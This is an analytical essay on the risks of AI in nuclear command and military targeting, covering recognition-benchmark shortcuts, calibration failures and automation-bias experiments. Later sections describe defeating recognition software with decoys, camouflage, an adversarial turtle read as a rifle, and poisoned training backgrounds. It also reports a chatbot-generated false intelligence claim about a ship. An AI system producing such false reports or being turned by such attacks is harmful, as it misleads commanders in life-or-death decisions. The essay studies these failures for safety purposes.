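The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. In one of their calculations, satellites pass over an enemy's roads about every 24 minutes, and drones and other aircraft help fill the gaps. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 24 kilometres between passes. Horowitz and colleagues reply that the calculation assumes all the attacker's sensors still work, which is plausible for a surprise attack in peacetime but much less so after weeks of conventional war.

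Hiding launchers also takes fewer resources than finding them. A launcher can wait in a tunnel or under a bridge, and an army can park inflatable copies in the open. If software could not distinguish 100 real launchers from 900 decoys, an attacker who aimed two warheads at every possible launcher would need 2,000 warheads, more than the United States is thought to have deployed. Better software could identify some decoys by their heat or tyre tracks, and the defender would then have to build better decoys.

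The attacker also has to succeed against every launcher. If it has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, five will survive on average. If misses are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. But misses may be correlated, for example if the software tends to find nearly all the launchers when it can recognise a new camouflage and very few when it cannot. The attacker would then have a better chance of destroying all of them, but would also risk leaving most of them intact.

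Missile submarines are even harder to target. An attacker must detect a faint sound, establish that it comes from a missile submarine, track the submarine, and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. It must do the same for every other missile submarine at almost the same time, because the loss of one would alert the rest. Horowitz and colleagues explain why swarms of cheap underwater drones would not easily solve this. Small drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they can send only small amounts of data over short distances through water. Drones could watch a narrow strait more easily, but among the nuclear powers only British and Chinese submarines have to pass through such straits to threaten their main targets. Recognition software has improved enormously since this analysis was written in 2019, but most of the argument rests on the properties of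 seawater, which have not changed.

According to one theory of stability, even a small chance that one warhead will survive should deter an attacker, because that warhead could destroy a city. This is persuasive if the attacker can choose peace instead. But a leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway may prefer an attack from five surviving launchers to one from a hundred. The difficulty of a disarming strike is therefore less reassuring in a crisis, when leaders are more likely to expect war.

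### Shanahan on what commanders believe

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, oversaw Project Maven in its first years and later led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2019 he said that nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the Defense Department, but that he would pause at nuclear command and control (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). His concern had widened by 11 September 2026, when he argued in a speech in Washington that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", and increasingly from AI that acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons (Shanahan, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

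He had set out the mechanism in his 2025 article. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could do so. A recognition model in Maven might mislabel a vehicle. An analyst might then ask a language model to summarise the day's sightings, and a staff officer might copy one line of the summary into a briefing. When that line reaches the president, nobody in the room may know that software produced it, and existing promises of human control would not prevent this.

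Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these nuclear systems. That seems to conflict with the Space Force's plan to filter missile tracks with machine learning, unless he meant something narrower. His argument about the indirect route is stronger, because armed forces openly use AI in conventional intelligence.

A week after the speech, CNN published an example. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces made plans to intercept it. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to examine the ship's cargo list, according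 to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's account. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

The case fits Shanahan's argument closely, because an ordinary analyst's use of a chatbot produced a false belief about nuclear weapons that spread through a conventional command. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, since American forces never boarded the ship, and boarding it would have been many steps from a nuclear exchange. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) nevertheless treats the episode as something that could have led to human extinction. Analysts also misread cargo lists without chatbots. The most important question is whether anyone who read the report knew how the analyst had produced it.

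Shanahan's main practical proposal is to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, but it would become less useful as AI spreads, because readers soon learn nothing from a disclosure that appears in every assessment.

Leaders may also start to disbelieve true reports. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said enemies with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In a crisis, a genuine video of an enemy standing down its forces would be of little use if the president's advisers assumed it was fake.

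### What theory can establish without data

Even without evidence from a nuclear war, theory can show that some claims are false, such as the claim that two sensors offer just as much protection when they share a program. Theory can also identify what an argument depends on, such as who gets the time that AI saves, which researchers can then measure. For example, observers at an exercise could record whether officers who receive a verdict two minutes earlier spend that time checking it.

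Fewer false tracks make a mistaken alarm less likely, but greater trust in the system makes the remaining mistakes more dangerous, and theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) are unusually frank about this limit in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, their study of how smaller wars might lead to larger ones. Their probabilities express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. They also warn that dangers with a common cause can be counted twice. A long list of ways in which AI could start a nuclear war may likewise contain several versions of one worry, that people will trust it too much.

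### Fail-safe reviews

Governments already hold some of the missing facts, and a fail-safe review is one way to collect them. Such a review is a broad, independent and regular examination of whether nuclear weapons and their supporting systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

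Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026) calls for a new round of fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states. Williams argues that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review would bring the two groups together to find out where AI is in use and what could go wrong. Accident theory also supports involving outsiders. Sagan found that people inside the system had reasons to hide its failures, and specialists who each know one part are unlikely to notice a dangerous interaction between two parts.

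There are serious objections to such a review. Williams concedes that earlier reviews assumed that officials could adequately test the technology and that it behaved largely as designed, which may no longer be true. The Pentagon aims to adopt new commercial models within 30 days, so a year-long review could approve software that the forces had already replaced. Shanahan's argument would extend the review to almost every intelligence system the military owns, and he writes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. A favourable report might therefore make leaders more confident in the technology than the reviewers were.

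The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard risk assessment that the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would lead. Their officials would already have the necessary security clearances and could repeat the assessment whenever a model changed, but they would be judging their own projects. Outsiders could therefore review the officials' work every few years.

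Neither would cover an accident that began with two countries' systems reacting to each other, because an American team cannot inspect Chinese or Russian software. Governments would have to discuss that danger directly. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* reports that no talks are under way even on how to implement the promise of human control.

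## Tests of the recognition software

Many public tests of how well software recognises military vehicles use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite records as it moves. Unlike ordinary cameras, it works at night and through cloud.

For more than 25 years the main test has been MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that American defence researchers collected in the 1990s. The software learns from images taken from the air at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then has to name the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

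### Naming vehicles from the grass around them

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Most of the public MSTAR images come from one grassy site, and the ground around each type of vehicle is much the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore learn to identify the vehicles in the test images from the ground around them. The details of the collection that might explain this pattern are not public.

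A network that sees only the vehicle and the ground close to it also does well, at 98.5 per cent, so the images contain enough information to recognise the vehicles properly. But the usual score doesn't show how much a network relies on the vehicle and how much on the grass. Shaya cites researchers' warnings about this from 2004 and 2005, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) describes what networks learn from MSTAR as "incorrect but valid for biased datasets".

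### From sandstone to city streets

Liu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. In one of its tests, a clear case of distribution shift, the network trains on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then must identify the same types at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Shaya ran this test with different parts of each image hidden. The table gives the percentage of vehicles the network identified correctly. Guessing would get 2.5 percent.

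| What the network could see | Held-out images, same ground | Images from new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7 | 30.8 |

In the new places, accuracy with the whole image fell from 97 per cent to 23 per cent. Hiding most of the background there raised accuracy by eight points, so a background clue that had helped on sandstone was now causing errors. Most of the loss remained, perhaps partly because a good deal of ground was still visible. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, and the box around a typical vehicle fills only about a third of that area.

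The fall in accuracy probably exaggerates the effect of moving to a new place. Shaya took the held-out images from the training set, and radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, so the 97 per cent overstates the software's accuracy. The test also counts confusing one type of car with another as an error, and 13 of the 40 types are cars. An officer who only needed to tell cars from trucks would see fewer mistakes. But some military distinctions are just as fine, such as telling a rocket launcher from an ordinary lorry on the same chassis.

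Other networks do badly on this test too. Shaya reports official results of 13 to 34 per cent. SARATR-X, a model that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 17 per cent in the new places. On the ordinary tests, it relied on the background more than did a network that had first trained on photographs. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point concludes that today's algorithms "cannot dependably generalize" beyond conditions like those of their training.

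Accuracy also falls when the viewing angle changes. A radar image of a vehicle consists largely of a few bright points where corners and edges reflect the beam. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which points dominate. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, although a larger collection might have.

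Having images of only some vehicle types from a given angle can be worse than having none from that angle. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained with images of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but not of the other ten. At a gap of 45 degrees, it named those ten correctly only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had no images of any vehicle from the test angle. It mistook nine in ten of their images for one of the 30 other types, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of the 30. It named those 30 correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

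Armed forces are likely to have gaps of this kind, because they collect many images of an enemy's tanks but few of local delivery lorries or newly unveiled launchers. If the same effect occurs in military software, it could label a lorry that is missing from the collection as one of the military vehicles in it. Shaya suggests that the software send an image to an analyst whenever the nearest example of a possible match comes from a very different angle. This would take little effort, because the force knows the angle of every image.

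### Infrared, satellite pictures and objects in space

In infrared images, a distant missile or aircraft may cover only a few pixels and have no visible shape, so software has to judge it largely by its movement. If the camera is moving, the background appears to move as well. *Decoupled Motion Representation Learning for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) shows examples in which existing methods missed the target or mistook the background's apparent movement for a target. Because the examples are used to promote a new method, they show that such errors happen but not how often.

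Vision-language models have the broader task of answering written questions about images. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 of them on 28 tasks with satellite and aerial images, including counting objects and spotting changes over time. It found weaknesses in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. The tasks were not military, and the benchmark, published in March, does not cover models released since.

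Telling warheads from decoys is harder to test in public because the real measurements are secret, and published studies mostly use simulations or laboratory models. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space, where there is no air to slow it, so software has to look for differences in temperature, wobble or radar reflection. One early American flight test, in June 1997, is better documented. A sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys, and the contractors said that their software had picked out the warhead. They also reported that the sensor often detected targets where there were none, according to a 2002 review by Congress's auditors. Government-funded scientists who examined the software expected it to succeed in a later test if the objects behaved as planned, but an enemy would try to make them behave differently.

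### A confident mistake

The best-known military example of distribution shift is an experimental program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

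Simpson's 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its answers while most of them were wrong. Later accounts can make it sound like an earlier accuracy score that fell to 25 per cent. Simpson gave no measured score for the original conditions and didn't say how many images were used. Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account can't show which change caused the errors. It is good evidence that a model can be highly confident in wrong answers, but it only weakly supports the exact accuracy figure.

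The program he described was poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores did not match how often it was right. An officer who trusted its scores would have expected one mistake in ten answers but got seven or eight. Raising the alarm threshold would have helped little, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

If engineers find that only 70 per cent of the answers with scores near 0.9 are correct, they can adjust the scores to match. But Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google showed in 2019 that, even after this kind of correction, image classifiers' scores became less trustworthy as the researchers made the test images blurrier, noisier or otherwise worse.

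Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recommends that screens show a margin of error beside each score, with the invented example of 92 per cent confidence and a calibration error of 15 points. That would be better than a bare score, but a margin that engineers measured under the original conditions would not have revealed the gap of about 65 points in Simpson's case. Shaya also calls the network's errors confident but reports no scores, so readers can tell how often it named the wrong vehicle but not how sure it was.

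### Maven in the field

Project Maven's first models went to Somalia in 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that they identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both figures could be correct if "accuracy" meant the share of real objects found. Software that finds 80 of 100 real objects and wrongly flags 90 other things has found 80 per cent of the objects, but 53 per cent of its detections are wrong.

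Kraus was reviewing *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives an example of distribution shift outside the laboratory. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not explain how success was measured, but a drop this large is plausible given Shaya's results.

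The same book describes a test in which Maven did much better than a person. As American forces were about to launch a strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. The test shows how software could prevent a civilian death, but the video was chosen because the analyst had been slow, so the result does not show how often Maven would be faster.

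Models can also improve quickly once engineers have the right data. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Engineers collected more satellite images, used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as examples, and retrained the models overnight. But enemies and seasons change, so a force has to keep collecting and labelling new images.

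### Where the 60 per cent came from

The most often quoted accuracy figures for Maven are 60 per cent for the software and 84 per cent for people, which Toh and Ayoub trace to a 2024 Bloomberg report. They write that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. Air Force Times credits the same report but refers to "objects" instead of tanks, calls the 60 per cent an overall figure, and puts accuracy in bad weather below 30 per cent. Neither account gives the number of images or the false-positive rate, which is needed to work out how many of the software's proposed targets would be wrong.

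The same 60 per cent figure reappeared in coverage of the 2026 war with Iran. Tech Brew correctly dated it to 2024. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presented about 60 per cent as Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign and concluded that roughly two in five of its targets contained serious errors. This appears to be the 2024 figure, since no public measurement from the war seems to support it.

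The conclusion would not follow even if the figure were new. Software that found 60 of 100 tanks and mistook three other objects for tanks would miss 40 per cent of the tanks, but about 95 per cent of its labels would be right. Confusion over what "accuracy" means may also explain why Trends Research (2026) lists "95%+ targeting accuracy" for the American side in the first days of the same war. That figure might be the share of labels that were right, the share of bombs that hit their aim points, or something else.

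Maven's current models are probably better than those of 2024, given how much AI has improved in two years. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. But it measures that improvement by how few staff a targeting team needs, and it gives no accuracy figure for the separate recognition models that feed the platform. The 60 per cent is therefore a poor guide to Maven today, and the Pentagon has not published a newer figure.

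### Training on attacks that have never happened

Few people get close enough to a Russian or Chinese missile launcher to photograph it from every side, whereas companies that build driverless cars can film as many pedestrians as they like. Engineers fill the gap with synthetic data (computer-generated images or signals), which is the only data they have for a large nuclear attack.

Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar images differ from real ones in the ground clutter, the reflections from the vehicle and the grainy noise called speckle. The public dataset SAMPLE pairs simulated images with real ones to study these differences, but it makes the task unusually easy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's simulations use computer models of the exact vehicles in the real images, and that the dataset's makers shifted the real images to line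 up the vehicles with the simulated ones. An engineer who has to simulate a foreign missile from a few parade photographs has neither advantage.

Synthetic data could also produce a shortcut like the grass in MSTAR. A warning system has plenty of real recordings of sunlight, aurora and ordinary launches. If all the attacks in its training data are simulated and all the harmless events are real, a network may learn to separate simulated data from real data. It would score very well in tests that use the same mix of data, but it could then classify a real attack as harmless because the sensor data would be real.

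To reduce this danger, engineers can also simulate harmless events and test the simulator on past attacks. For example, they could simulate one of Iran's mass salvos and compare the result with what the satellites recorded. A close match would justify more trust in simulations of similar missiles under similar conditions. It would give much less reason to trust a simulation in which an enemy interferes with the sensors while launching several hundred intercontinental missiles, some of types that no satellite has seen in flight.

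### Decoys and disguise

An enemy can deliberately cause false positives with decoys, which waste weapons, and false negatives with camouflage. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, although this change was not intended as a disguise.

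Public measurements of these effects in war are scarce. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is an estimate from an interview, but he builds such drones and has little reason to understate their performance. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

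In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a toy turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in two. They had full access to the classifier, which an enemy would rarely have. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot whose software had spent six days learning to detect Marines. All eight succeeded, using tricks that a human sentry would have noticed at once. The sample was small, and engineers could retrain the software on those tricks, but the Marines would then look for new ones.

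Someone can also tamper with the training data. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), researchers altered the backgrounds of MSTAR training images, and the resulting model's accuracy fell significantly on unaltered images. They could detect the problem by measuring which parts of the image the model relied on. An ordinary test would miss it if the test images had the same alteration.

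### What the test images leave out

Every image in MSTAR or ATRNet-STAR contains a vehicle, so the software only has to name it. In war, it also has to search ground where most places contain no target. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching the roughly 80 square kilometres a fleeing launcher could reach in five minutes would produce about 800 false detections and at most one correct one. The review does not give the detection threshold used, and a stricter one would lower the rate.

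A correct label may also be insufficient. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so an officer can't tell from the label "T-72" whose tank it is, even though benchmarks count that label as correct.

Some differences between tests and real use favour the software. A drone can circle for another look, and an analyst can compare the image with intercepted calls. But a model will probably repeat a mistake from one video frame to the next, so ten frames don't give it ten independent chances to get the answer right.

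Putting a model on a weapon adds practical problems that have little to do with image tests. Manson says in the podcast that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the United States is developing. Maven's models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the algorithms arrived late and were difficult to fit to many kinds of drone, and some companies preferred their own.

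Armed forces could learn more by checking a random sample of places after a battle, including some where the software found nothing. A photograph of a burnt-out launcher confirms one correct detection, but counting the launchers that the software missed requires searching the ground it reported as empty.

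## Experiments on the people who use it

Recognition software makes mistakes, so much depends on whether the people who check its output catch them. Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

Automation bias can lead people to accept a false target because the software proposed it (an error of commission) or to miss a real launch because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it has proved reliable.

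### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how well about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

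How often people changed their answers depended on how much they knew about AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of it switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The 16 per cent figure is the least certain because it comes from the end of a fitted curve, where there were few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Other effects were small. For example, describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

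These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer, leaving little reason to switch. With two possible answers, random advice differs from the participant's answer about half the time, so the rate of switching after conflicting advice may have been nearly twice as high.

Switching can be reasonable. Participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have got 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Knowing more about AI seemed to help people use the advice well. Among those who did badly in practice, about half of the switches corrected a mistake for people who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for people who knew most.

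In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often for both.

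Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets from people who chose to apply, so they may have differed from the civilians before any training. The civilians also took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The comparison did not reproduce the effect of AI knowledge, although the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

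Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much more common failing than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because the 516 cadet trials they counted roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

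### When there is nothing to check

People defer much more when they can't check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures of places, each marked as enemy or civilian and shown for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its answer, and then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

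The robot warned people that it could be wrong, and its assessments were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. A talking humanoid was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box.

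Participants were unsure of their memories, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it would have been sensible if that had been true, but they were wrong to assume the robot was competent without evidence.

If the West Point cadets were right as often as in practice, they probably gave up a correct answer in only about 10 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed. One likely reason for the difference is that the cadets had a guide for identifying the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. If so, human review should work better for image recognition, where an analyst can look at the picture, than for pattern-of-life analysis or a fused warning score.

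Some military judgements have no right answer to check them against. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025, *Robots in the moral loop*) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then asked them to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after advice to protect civilians. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so it is hard to know how many would have changed anyway.

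### Officers approving strikes

The experiment closest to real target approval had the opposite result. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Michael Gross, Ryan Shandler and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human analysts rather than software, and that the researchers found no automation bias. He cautions that this is one study with clear limits.

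The experiment is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. An officer who trusts software less than analysts might approve 60 per cent of the targets it proposes and 70 per cent of theirs, but still be unable to tell which of the software's targets are wrong. Participants in an experiment also have less reason to hurry than people in a war in which, according to press reports, some reviews took about 20 seconds.

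Senior American officers also have reservations about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of a hypothetical AI system. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was highly precise, remained partly under human control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, so an officer who insisted on human control when answering it may still accept a wrong target at the end of a long shift.

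### After many false alarms

An operator who has answered hundreds of false alarms may start ignoring alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect depends heavily on the share of alarms that are true. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues interrupted students at a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. Most students responded at roughly the same rate, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms and can't tell true ones from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

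In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 university students searched sonar images for mines with help from recognition software. The researchers kept the software's accuracy at 83 per cent but changed the balance between false alarms and missed mines. At one setting it flagged 12 per cent of the images without mines and missed 22 per cent of the mines, while at the other these figures were 24 and 10 per cent.

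When the software gave more false alarms, the students did not start ignoring it, and those who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine. This makes sense because half the images contained a mine, so 79 per cent of the alarms were true even at the higher false-alarm rate. If only one image in 1,000 had contained a mine, about 0.4 per cent of the alarms would have been true, and the students might well have behaved differently. The software also did not make them more accurate. After practice, they were right 84 per cent of the time on their own and 81 or 82 per cent with the software.

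Professionals sometimes keep responding to alarms even when many are false. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 real collision warnings from American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers can usually see on their screens why a warning has sounded, so checking it takes little effort.

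Automation bias is more likely when the machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A missile-warning crew sees false tracks every day and may learn to dismiss them. But it almost never sees a false report of a nuclear attack, so it gets little practice in doubting one the way Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and could trust it too readily.

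### Testing the usual remedies

In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detail about the intelligence removed the gap between their approval rates for human and machine recommendations. That is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

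Confidence scores have also had mixed results. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people relied on an AI more when it gave a high score, as they should, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Relying on high scores would have done harm with the missile-recognition program that Major General Simpson described, which was highly confident in its wrong answers. Telling Knocton's students the false-alarm rate increased their trust in the software and made their judgements steadier when the setting changed, but did not make them better at telling mines from other objects.

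Linda Skitka and colleagues tested training and a second reviewer in a simulated flight task in 2000. Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and working in pairs reduced neither. The same mistake can mislead two people who watch the same display, so a second reviewer would probably help more by working from the original evidence without seeing the software's output.

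Delaying the machine's answer may help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with breast X-rays in which cancers were rare. People who searched each image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. Those who searched first missed 21 per cent of cancers, compared with 32 per cent in a separate experiment where people could call up the marks when they wanted. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures such as a forced wait made people rely less on wrong AI advice about healthy meals, though people disliked these measures.

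Making people decide first is not enough by itself. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments decided first, and many still gave up correct answers. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save, because an analyst who has to examine every vehicle before seeing its label cannot get through 1,000 proposed targets a day. Commanders could still require it for strikes in populated areas, where a mistake would do the most harm.

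### From volunteers to professionals

Most of the participants were students or online volunteers who lost little or nothing by being wrong. Officers would presumably take a real strike more seriously, but they would also be more tired, since a watch can last all night and the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but performance with the cues held steady as they tired.

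The experiments also gave participants far more wrong advice than a useful system would. About half the advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong. An analyst whose software is wrong once in 50 cases has less reason to stay alert, so the 8 per cent error rate among cadets may be too optimistic.

Researchers have found automation bias in professionals. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots generally shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. The pilots had far more training than Holbrook's volunteers and still trusted the warning, as Patriot missile crews trusted theirs in 2003. Only one study has found a preference for human intelligence in strike decisions, though its participants were military personnel. Nobody appears to have repeated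 Holbrook's experiment with trained drone crews, or shown that the curve linking AI knowledge to switching holds for serving officers.

Armed forces could measure how well their own reviewers catch false targets. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, a targeting staff could similarly add known false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers reject when working at different speeds.

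### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate a decision because it wants to frighten an enemy, even if it does not expect the machine to be more accurate. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer could likewise claim to be unable to back down.

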